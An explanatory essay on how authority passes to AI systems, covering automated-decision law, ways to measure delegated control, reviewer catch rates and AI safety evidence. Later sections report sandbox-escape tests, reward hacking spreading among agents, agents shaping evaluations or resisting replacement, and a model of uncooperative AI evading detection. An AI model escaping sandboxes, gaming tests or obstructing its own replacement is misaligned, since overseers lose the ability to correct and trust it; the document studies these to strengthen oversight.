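Britain has loosened its limits on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22 with rules that came into force in February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in most cases if they tell the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Act classifies a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so having someone sign off a decision without reading it should not be enough to avoid the safeguards. Ministers can make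 regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

### Robodebt and SyRI

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how long an unlawful system can operate. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for benefit recipients it had overpaid. The records gave a person's income for the year, but entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, so the system averaged the annual figure across fortnights. If someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would make it appear that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no income, and that she owed money.

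Government staff had previously investigated such discrepancies. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debts themselves, often with payslips from years earlier. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly found that averaging could not prove a debt. Those rulings cancelled individual debts. An appeal would have exposed the whole scheme to a binding judgment, but the government did not appeal and kept sending notices.

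In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt was invalid, and it abandoned the method. It had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million in compensation in a first settlement, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. The scheme was unlawful because the evidence could not support the debts, so an officer who calculated them the same way by hand would have broken the same law. Automation let the government repeat the mistake hundreds of thousands of times with few people in a position to notice.

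In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch government system that made no final decisions. SyRI combined government records on work, tax, benefits, housing and debts to identify people who might be committing fraud, and officials then decided whether to investigate them. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had not disclosed the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people concerned could check them. The court did not need to settle whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22. The ruling is useful against systems that gain influence by selecting which cases people look at.

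### Weapons, nuclear forces and company boards

US policy does not require a human to approve every lethal attack. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets. Senior officials must review many such weapons before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is an internal policy, the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, as long as it notifies Congress.

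The US commitment on nuclear weapons is stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2024 defence law, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these commitments would rule out the 20-second approval described earlier.

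Company law reserves some roles for humans more plainly. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be human. Germany has the same rule for the management boards of public companies. Britain requires at least one human director and lets other companies fill the remaining seats, which still excludes AI systems because they are not companies.

An all-human board can still follow an AI system's advice on everything. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers and carefully chosen experts, but it expects them to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting, with no written analysis of the price. A year later Delaware allowed companies to exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and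 many did. The boards in Critch's production web could probably satisfy these rules until late in the story.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the Albanian prime minister, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government. Rama said it would take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. Diella had previously helped people find documents on a government website.

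Under Albania's constitution, a minister must be eligible to sit in parliament, and therefore an adult citizen. The president's decree gave Rama responsibility for creating a virtual minister and making it work, but did not appoint Diella to any office. Formal authority therefore stayed with Rama, who answers to parliament, and with the officials already named in the procurement laws. A losing bidder who wanted to challenge a contract would have to bring the case against a public body, since nobody can sue Diella.

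The title could still have political effects. Officials may hesitate to overrule a system that Prime Minister Rama has called incorruptible, and he could blame it for an unpopular contract. If officials accepted every ranking it produced, it would hold real authority over public spending, whatever its title. A similar system with an ordinary name in a procurement office would have just as much power and attract much less attention.

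### The tax agency in court

The tax agency's four steps would face different kinds of legal challenge. The table assumes a country with the European rules and a statute like Germany's.

| Step | What a court could examine | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting decisions | Whether officers really consider the drafts | Lawful if they do |
| Deciding routine cases | Whether a statute allows it, with safeguards | Lawful |
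| Designing the audit rules | Whether checks are random and people can scrutinise the rules | Partly open to challenge |
| Advising on budget and staff | Whether the minister had the power to decide | Almost certainly lawful |

German tax law would have blocked part of the third step. It lets tax offices use automated systems to choose which returns officials examine, but requires that a sufficient number be selected at random. Officials must also be able to pick any case for examination, and the authorities have to check regularly that the system works. Under these rules, an AI system could not lawfully decide which of its own decisions escaped review. But the law also keeps the details of these systems secret where publication could help tax evaders, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials follow the rules.

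The fourth step is the hardest to challenge because ministers are free to take advice. The forecast did not lead to any unlawful tax bills, and a court would have no obvious reason to ask who suggested employing fewer assessors.

A rule requiring a human decision has value even though an agency can always find a person to sign, because courts can examine whether that person's role was real. They were doing this long before AI. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had a policy of refusing permission for such sites unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court set aside the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let a colleague decide.

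Judges have since applied the same approach to software. Uber dismissed several drivers whom its systems had flagged for fraud, and argued that its employees had reviewed each case. A Dutch court accepted this in 2021, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the dismissals as automated decisions. Sales suggested that oversight by British officials must be more than a "token gesture", and that the official should have considered all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

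This reply works well against an agency whose officers sign without reading, though American courts may be less willing to look behind a formal approval. It is weaker in the more ordinary case, where officers read each draft carefully but know much less than the system does. Those officers would pass most of Sales's tests, and judges are poorly placed to settle the empirical question of whether the officers' review would catch the system's errors.

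A claimant also has to prove what happened inside the agency. British courts reviewing government decisions rely mainly on written evidence and rarely order disclosure of documents or hear witnesses. Sales expected challenges to automated systems to require expert evidence and perhaps access to confidential code, within short time limits. He also asked whether a claimant would have to show that an entire system was flawed, which would be much harder than finding a mistake in one tax bill.

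Even a successful claimant may not change much. A court can order the agency to decide a case again with a human in charge, but it cannot supply trained assessors. If a ruling invalidated millions of past assessments, the government would be under strong pressure to validate them by statute, as Britain did with its automated penalties. The agency's dependence on the system would also give the government a reason to make relying on it lawful.

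Courts have occasionally considered how much power has been transferred in total. In its 2009 ruling on the EU's Lisbon Treaty, Germany's Constitutional Court held that parliament could hand over many powers but had to keep enough to shape life in the country. It named criminal law, the use of force, taxation and spending among the subjects that needed particular protection. A court could apply the same reasoning to AI, and the tax agency's system would be an obvious first case. That would be harder, though, because the treaty listed the powers it transferred, while delegations to AI systems would be spread over thousands of contracts, budgets and office procedures, most of which would never come before a court.

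## Measuring how much control has passed to AI

A court or parliament that wanted to limit the total power delegated to AI systems would first need to know how much had been delegated. Nobody publishes that figure. Companies and governments mostly count how many people use AI, how often, and at what cost. Five other quantities would come closer to measuring delegated power.

| Quantity | How an auditor could measure it |
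|---|---|
| Share of decisions | Count the decisions in which the AI system chose the outcome, even if a person then signed it |
| Stakes | Record the money and rights affected, and how many later decisions each one settles |
| Rate of change | Count how often a person altered the outcome |
| Catch rate | Give reviewers decisions that are known to be bad and see how many they notice |
| Withdrawal time | Rehearse working without the system, and calculate how long a full replacement would take |

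Withdrawal time can be several years. Suppose the tax agency's system assesses 3 million returns a year, or 12,000 per working day, and a human assessor can do ten a day. Replacing the system would take 1,200 assessors. If the agency has 40 left and can train 200 a year, withdrawal would take almost six years.

Usage figures don't directly measure any of these quantities. A minister who follows an AI system's budget forecast once hands over far more control than a clerk who has the system correct the spelling in 500 letters. Spending figures have the same problem, because an agency that switches to a cheaper system can spend less while delegating more. Both figures can suggest where to look, since a function with no AI use has not passed to AI.

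### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released on 17 September 2026, is the best-known attempt to measure delegation itself. In it, the company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

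Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than 60 tasks involved in building AI and uses a scale from 0 to 5 to describe AI's role in a task. At level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of the task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. AI works with little or no human involvement only at level 5.

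So the figure does not mean that Claude makes 26% of Anthropic's decisions. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) described the worry as a shift to AI making more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. A task can reach level 4 without that shift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

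Other measures of the same company give very different results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and that human review of that code has become the bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people still review the code, but a bottleneck also gives managers a reason to review less.

The index can also exaggerate the speed of the rise. If a quarter of the tasks moved from just below level 4 to just above it, the index would jump by 25 points even though little had changed in any one task. Epoch AI also called its own ratings quite subjective. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, similarly thought that a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk. It cited the survey's sample size and framing, and the difficulty people have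 in answering such questions accurately.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quoted a projection, extrapolated from the series, that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Mowshowitz also reported METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress in AI capabilities is about twice as fast as before (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), probably in large part because AI does some of the work. Neither estimate shows whether Anthropic's staff would notice if Claude took the research in a bad direction.

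### How closely people supervise AI agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how customers supervise Claude, using data from Claude Code, its programming agent, and 998,481 actions taken by agents that customers had built on its models. Claude Code usually worked for about 45 seconds before stopping, but the longest one in a thousand runs grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Duration is a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

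People gave Claude more freedom as they got used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had switched from approving every step to watching and intervening when necessary.

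That is plausible, but only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because Claude was too slow or because they already had enough help. If the same proportion held for experienced users, they supplied missing context or corrections in about 3% of turns.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see whether customers reviewed the work later. People had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. The low share of irreversible actions is reassuring about accidents but less informative about delegation, because the tax agency could quickly reverse any single assessment and still be unable to do without the system.

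Anthropic also studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, and found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of those about how to do it. This comes closest to a direct measure of the share of decisions made by AI, though only for programming. Anthropic (2026) found that in slightly under half of ordinary conversations in November 2025, people handed the task over to Claude rather than working through it together. This is an imperfect measure of control, because a person can hand over something as minor as a shopping list, or work closely with Claude on a decision that Claude ends up making for them.

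Approval rates are even harder to interpret. Users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. Most of those requests may well have deserved approval, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### Influence on what users believe and want

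People can also lose control when an AI system changes what they want, which none of these figures measure. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values.

The severe forms were rare. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort beliefs, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Software development made up roughly 40% of use and carried little of this risk, so the average understates the risk in more personal conversations. The researchers could see that harm had happened in fewer cases, but a conversation seldom shows what someone does afterwards.

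Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so satisfaction surveys and complaints would be a poor way to detect this kind of influence. The study covers one company's chatbot during one week. It measures effects on individuals, so a conversation in which a minister adopts an AI system's view of the budget would count as one among millions.

### Governments and armed forces

Government figures are mostly lists of projects. The US Government Accountability Office found that the federal agencies it examined reported 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024, while uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. A chatbot that summarises meetings and a system that screens benefit claims each count as one use.

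Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report domestic violence, and its rating affects how much protection a woman receives. Officers have accepted the rating in about 95% of cases, but that figure alone isn't enough to tell whether they agreed with the software or deferred to it.

Information on military use is patchier. The US inventories leave out the Department of Defense. In 2024, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that about 20 people in a US Army corps, using the Maven targeting software, could do work that had taken roughly 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. The ratio is only a rough guide because the army was comparing exercises with a war, but a unit of 20 could not return to the old method quickly.

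In 2024, the magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each target proposed by a system called Lavender, mainly to check that the person was male. Its sources were six unnamed intelligence officers. Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because armed forces do not publish review times or error rates.

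### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Experiments on human reviewers suggest that many would miss errors even if they had more time. In a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid that usually warned them of events. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag. Students without the aid, who had the same instruments, missed about 3%.

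Training reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

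Reviewers may also get worse as AI systems improve. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searched images for hidden objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything look less carefully. If this also holds for paperwork, reviewers will miss a larger share of an AI system's errors as it makes fewer of them.

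Automation bias is not universal. In two Dutch experiments with about 1,500 people, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that participants followed an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice, though they may still have trusted both too much. Together, the studies justify doubt about any reviewer when nobody has measured how often that reviewer catches errors, but they do not establish the rate for a particular office.

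### Planting errors at the tax agency

Suppose officers at the tax agency review 10,000 of the AI system's decisions in a year and change 200, or 2%. The director regards this as proof that the system is accurate, but the figure also fits a critic's explanation that the officers are barely reading the decisions.

To find out who is right, the agency secretly adds 500 decisions with known errors to the officers' files, and removes them before any taxpayer is affected. The officers catch 100 of them, so their catch rate is 20%. If they catch the system's own errors at the same rate, then

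true error rate = rate of change ÷ catch rate = 2% ÷ 20% = 10%.

The system has therefore made about 1,000 errors in the reviewed cases, and the officers have missed about 800 of them. If the officers had caught 95% of the planted errors, the system's true error rate would be about 2.1%, and they would have missed only about ten errors.

Planting more errors makes the estimate more precise. With 500 planted errors, and allowing only for chance, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 16.5% to 23.5%, which implies an error rate between 8.5% and 12%. With only 50, of which officers caught ten, the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 18%.

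The calculation also assumes that all 200 changes were improvements. If officers wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions, the system's error rate is only about 5%. The agency would need independent experts to check a sample of the changes.

The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, or the officers will look more careful than they are. The AI system should not choose the errors, just as it should not choose which of its decisions people check. Catching a mistake in one tax bill is different from recognising a bad audit rule, so the agency would have to test its board separately, for example with draft rules that include some known to be harmful.

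Airports have used this method for years. Software adds images of guns or bombs to the scans of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. Seeing a fake bomb every so often also gives screeners a reason to keep looking.

### Proposals for regular reporting

Researchers have proposed similar checks for the companies that build AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research and how this affects oversight. Strange Attractor's *Measuring AI R&D Automation* sorts the measures into controlled experiments, staff surveys, records of daily work and facts about the organisation.

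The most useful idea in the proposal is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because AI systems produce more work to check while companies employ fewer people who understand it. It could also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in a way employees would not accept, and researchers freed from routine work could spend the time on oversight.

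Chan and colleagues suggested that companies start by recording where they use AI in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and what their AI systems are permitted to do. Counting the errors that reviewers had missed in the past would take the most effort, but of the 14 measures it would be the closest to a catch rate. They recommended using the measures together. For instance, more AI in high-stakes decisions would be much more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

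In November 2026, Apollo Research, which proposed the three degrees of loss of control, called for reporting on handoff, the passing of work and decisions from people to AI systems. Such reports would be more useful if they also covered who could take the work back and how long that would take.

### EleutherAI's early-warning model

Measurements would be even more useful if they helped to predict how much control AI will have in future. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has built a mathematical model of whether people can keep control of AI systems that help to build their successors. Its researchers hope that something like it could become an early-warning system, though they do not claim to have built one yet. Reliable warnings would help people to justify drastic action when it is needed and avoid it otherwise.

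The model divides the work AI does to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, and uncooperative work makes this harder. Work in each pool tends to produce more of the same kind. Some cooperative work accidentally produces uncooperative systems (leakage), while monitoring and repair move work back to the cooperative pool.

A simplified version shows why the balance is fragile. Let u be the uncooperative share and l the fraction of cooperative work that leaks in each generation. Suppose that cooperative systems do the repairs, so they fix a fraction f(1 − u) of the uncooperative work, which shrinks as u grows. Leakage and repair balance when

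l(1 − u) = f(1 − u)u, so u = l/f.

If l is 5% and f is 20%, the uncooperative share settles at 25%. If l rises to 20%, the share climbs to 100%, because no cooperative systems are left to make repairs. Human auditors who always fixed 20% would hold it at 50%.

EleutherAI's full model has more parts, including ways of escaping detection that accumulate over time. On its central estimates, uncooperative work also settles at about 25%, well above the researchers' high-risk threshold of 10%. Halving the leakage, or making detection and repair three to six times as effective as assumed, would bring the share just below that threshold. No single handoff decides the outcome. On the typical path to failure, the share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI begins contributing as much to AI development as people do, and on the fastest paths it does so after about five months.

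These results depend on the debatable assumptions that both pools have the same ability to reproduce, apart from leakage, that leakage stays constant, and that all misbehaviour is the kind that spreads to later systems. The researchers accept that the last assumption is untrue today, and that the uncooperative share would stay small if it remained untrue.

Observed misbehaviour is also an imperfect warning signal. It usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but every good path in the model has a bad one that looks almost the same. The researchers recommend retesting old AI systems with newer methods to learn how much the original tests missed.

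The model has a larger gap when applied to authorised delegation. It counts an obedient system as cooperative, so people could hand over everything to such systems without triggering the model's warning. The researchers thought the model might be adaptable to gradual disempowerment but did not try to adapt it. An adapted version would need to track whether people could still judge the systems' work and take it back.

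### How an index could mislead

A single index of AI control would be easier to report but could mislead, because the result depends on how decisions are weighted. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions, of which 990 are routine and ten set the rules or the budget. If AI makes all the routine ones and people make the other ten, AI's share is 99%. If each of the ten counts as much as 1,000 routine decisions, AI's share is 9%. Both weightings are defensible, so a minister could choose whichever suited the argument. Averages can also mislead, because a country that had delegated only the command of its missiles to AI would score very low.

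An organisation can also improve its score without changing much. To raise its rate of change, an agency could tell officers to correct the wording of a few hundred letters. To lower its share of AI decisions, it could have officers click once more before each decision took effect.

AI companies face the same temptation with technical measures. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits on AI development based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure ignores what a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, and that companies could game it by shifting effort there. Anthropic prefers to include the allocation of computing power among its measures, partly because, as Wheatley reported, it is among the easiest inputs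 to verify. But the quantities that are easiest to verify are often the least informative about who really holds authority. Counting chips, for example, does not show an inspector whether a manager understood what she approved.

Secrecy limits what outsiders can check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data but then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, which is much better than having only the company's word.

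But even people with access to the same data may disagree about it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers who can see only the redacted version have little basis for judging who is right.

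Chan and colleagues suggested that companies could report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry-wide totals. The totals would reveal a general trend towards delegation without exposing trade secrets, but they could hide a single company that had stopped checking its AI systems' work. Confidential reporting would also not help with governments' own use of AI, because the body that collects the figures may want to conceal them.

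## Which safety evidence bears on this risk

There are few figures on delegation, but AI developers publish reports on how their models behave in safety tests. An official deciding how much authority to give an AI system will turn to them. Most of the results concern whether a system would defect, but people can also lose control of a system that never defects, by delegating authority to it.

One way to sort the safety evidence is to ask whether the results would differ if delegation were going badly. Delegation is going badly if people are losing the ability to steer and stop the AI systems they have put in charge, even though no system disobeys.

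| Evidence | If delegation is going well | If it is going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for unauthorised actions | Few or no violations | Few or no violations |
| Accuracy on routine cases | High | High |
| Advice on closely matched options | The adviser picks AI about half the time | The adviser may pick AI much more often |
| Errors planted in reviewers' files | Reviewers catch most of them | Reviewers miss many |
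| Errors of an AI system and its AI checker | Mostly different | Often the same |
| Trial withdrawal of the system | Staff can do the work | Staff cannot |

Tests for unauthorised actions and accuracy figures can't tell the two situations apart, however useful they are for other purposes.

### Tests for unauthorised actions

AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system where they can use only certain files, programs and connections. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something outside the sandbox, such as a password, would help the model finish its task, but nobody has authorised the model to leave.

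*Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 misused what it found outside the sandbox in about a quarter of these tests. The latest models, including Mythos 5.2, did so in less than 2%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the fall, because Mythos 5.2 was roughly twice as good as Mythos 5.1 at finding bugs in Firefox, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Recent models still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but they seldom misused what was there. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not treat these figures as real-world rates and has not established why the newer models do better.

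Models may also behave well because they recognise a trap. The UK's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether such traps provide meaningful evidence. Records of real use add evidence that doesn't depend on traps. In September 2026 Anthropic reported finding workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, all aimed at finishing the user's task. Claude had taken harmful actions in several security incidents that Anthropic reviewed, but Anthropic found that the models had kept to their assigned exercises and had not hidden the evidence.

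These tests provide good evidence about defection but poor evidence about granted power, because they count an action as misconduct only if it crosses a boundary that people have set. When people move the boundary, the same action no longer counts as misconduct. If the tax agency gives its AI system access to every bank account in the country, the system can read them all without committing a violation, so its violations could fall while its power grew.

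### What 3,000 clean tests are worth

Suppose the tax agency's system goes through 3,000 such tests without a violation. If its true rate of violations were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The agency can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%, at least in situations like the tests. A system that never breaks the rules is also about 400 times more likely to produce this result than one that breaks them 0.2% of the time.

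Now suppose an official thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that delegation is going badly. The odds after a new piece of evidence are

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if delegation is going badly ÷ chance of it if delegation is going well).

If we expect no violations in either situation, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however many clean tests there are.

The matched-decision test described earlier, in which an AI adviser chooses between closely matched options, can move the odds on a different question: whether the adviser is biased. Suppose a biased adviser would recommend the AI option 70% of the time and a fair one 50%. Over 100 decisions, the agency's adviser recommends AI 68 times. The ratio is

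(0.7 ÷ 0.5)⁶⁸ × (0.3 ÷ 0.5)³² ≈ 690.

The result is roughly 690 times as likely if the adviser is biased as it is if the adviser is fair. An official who began with odds of 1 to 4 that the adviser was biased should now put them at about 170 to 1. The test can also provide evidence of fairness. If the adviser had recommended AI only 55 times, that result would have been about 88 times as likely from a fair adviser as from a biased one.

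The calculation assumes that the 100 decisions are independent. If they are ten decisions, each reworded ten times, the adviser has answered only ten questions, and seven pro-AI answers out of ten would favour bias over fairness by little more than 2 to 1. Even with a fair adviser, competition and a growing backlog would remain as causes of excessive delegation.

### Agents with lasting authority

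AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that models were trying, unprompted, to copy themselves or hide their abilities. It also found that people were increasingly trusting AI agents with high-stakes work such as transferring assets, and only this second finding bears on authorised delegation.

Trials of AI-run businesses come closer than hour-long tests to showing what happens when an agent keeps its authority for months. In 2025 Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, which they called Claudius, lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them.

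Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer second phase, with newer models and shops in three cities. Weekly losses became rare, largely because Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, had better tools and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. People still had to approve purchases. Claudius did not seem to be seeking power, but it was too accommodating to whoever was talking to it. After a muddled vote on what to name the AI agent serving as the shop's chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

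A test of whether an agent can escape its sandbox would probably have missed this weakness, since an agent can hand authority to the wrong person without escaping. Taking back control was easy because the overseers had set up the shop, they had another chief executive ready, and nobody depended on what it sold.

The most useful finding for authorised delegation was that, after many months, employees had largely stopped trying to trick Claudius, and an AI-run shop had come to seem normal to them. Anthropic brought in reporters from the Wall Street Journal to put it under pressure again. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones in this trial, which are now about a year old, but that could lead people to relax even sooner.

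Anthropic has since moved on to a marketplace experiment, according to *Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business* (2026). It still uses Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the shop, which appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Such trials mostly measure how well an agent does its job. They would be more informative about delegation if researchers also recorded how often the agent proposed a larger role for itself, how closely people checked its work after six months, and how long those people took to resume the work themselves.

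### Whether systems accept being replaced

A developer can test directly whether an agent cooperates with being replaced by telling it that another system will take over its work, then checking whether it passes on complete records. An agent that holds records back could make it much harder for people to withdraw its authority.

Anthropic has published case studies of agents that acted against their users' instructions, for example by protecting another model, shaping an evaluation or steering a human coworker. Each of these behaviours could obstruct an attempt to withdraw authority delegated to an AI. An agent that shaped the evaluation of its own replacement might keep its role without exceeding its formal permissions.

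A bad test result is more informative than a good one, because a system that readily gives up a small task might still resist losing a large one, or might have cooperated because it recognised the test.

### Systems that make the same mistakes

Many plans for supervising AI rely on a second AI system to check the first. Suppose the tax agency's system and its checker each get 5% of returns wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.25% of returns, or 7,500 of the agency's 3 million. If the checker misses half of the first system's errors, both will be wrong on 2.5%, or 75,000 returns. The checker is equally accurate in both cases, so an audit of the checker alone would not reveal the difference.

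Project Vend provides a small example of an AI supervisor that shared many blind spots with the agent it supervised. The AI chief executive was supposed to impose discipline on another AI agent, Claudius, but both ran on the same underlying model. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, neither agent saw a problem. A human colleague had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

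Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random errors on questions with four options would match only a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The overlap may differ on tax returns, so an agency would need to measure it on its own work, for example by giving both systems the same files with planted errors.

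### Cheating that spreads through approval

AI systems can also pick up bad practices from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them using one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

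When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents who saw one still cheated.

Cheating also spread without any labels. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Honest agents could slow the spread by posting warnings, but warnings worked better before the record had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one that the record had already accepted.

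These agents were breaking an explicit rule, so the experiments are not examples of authorised delegation. They are still relevant because approval caused much of the damage. Agents often said they copied the cheat because it had been accepted. In the tax agency, an officer might carelessly approve one doubtful deduction, and other AI systems that consulted the file might treat it as a precedent. Testing each system alone would have given little warning of this.

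Other details make the results less alarming. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The agents in the large networks all followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. Vaid recommended that systems label work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The same rule would be sensible for an office staffed by AI agents.

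### Evidence about institutions

Withdrawing an AI system can fail because the system resists or because the institution can't do the work without it. Suppose the tax agency's system has a 2% chance of resisting and, independently, the agency has a 40% chance of being unable to cope without it. The chance of a successful withdrawal is then 0.98 × 0.6, or about 59%. Making the system perfectly cooperative would raise this to 60%, while halving the chance that the agency could not cope would raise it to 78%. With other figures, resistance could matter more, but nobody can know which problem is larger without examining the institution.

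Research on oversight mostly examines the AI system. AISI's study of oversight lists four places to look for problems: a model's internal computations, its written reasoning, its actions and its messages to other AI systems. AISI warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on. But even perfect access to all four places would not show a director whether the staff could still assess a tax return themselves.

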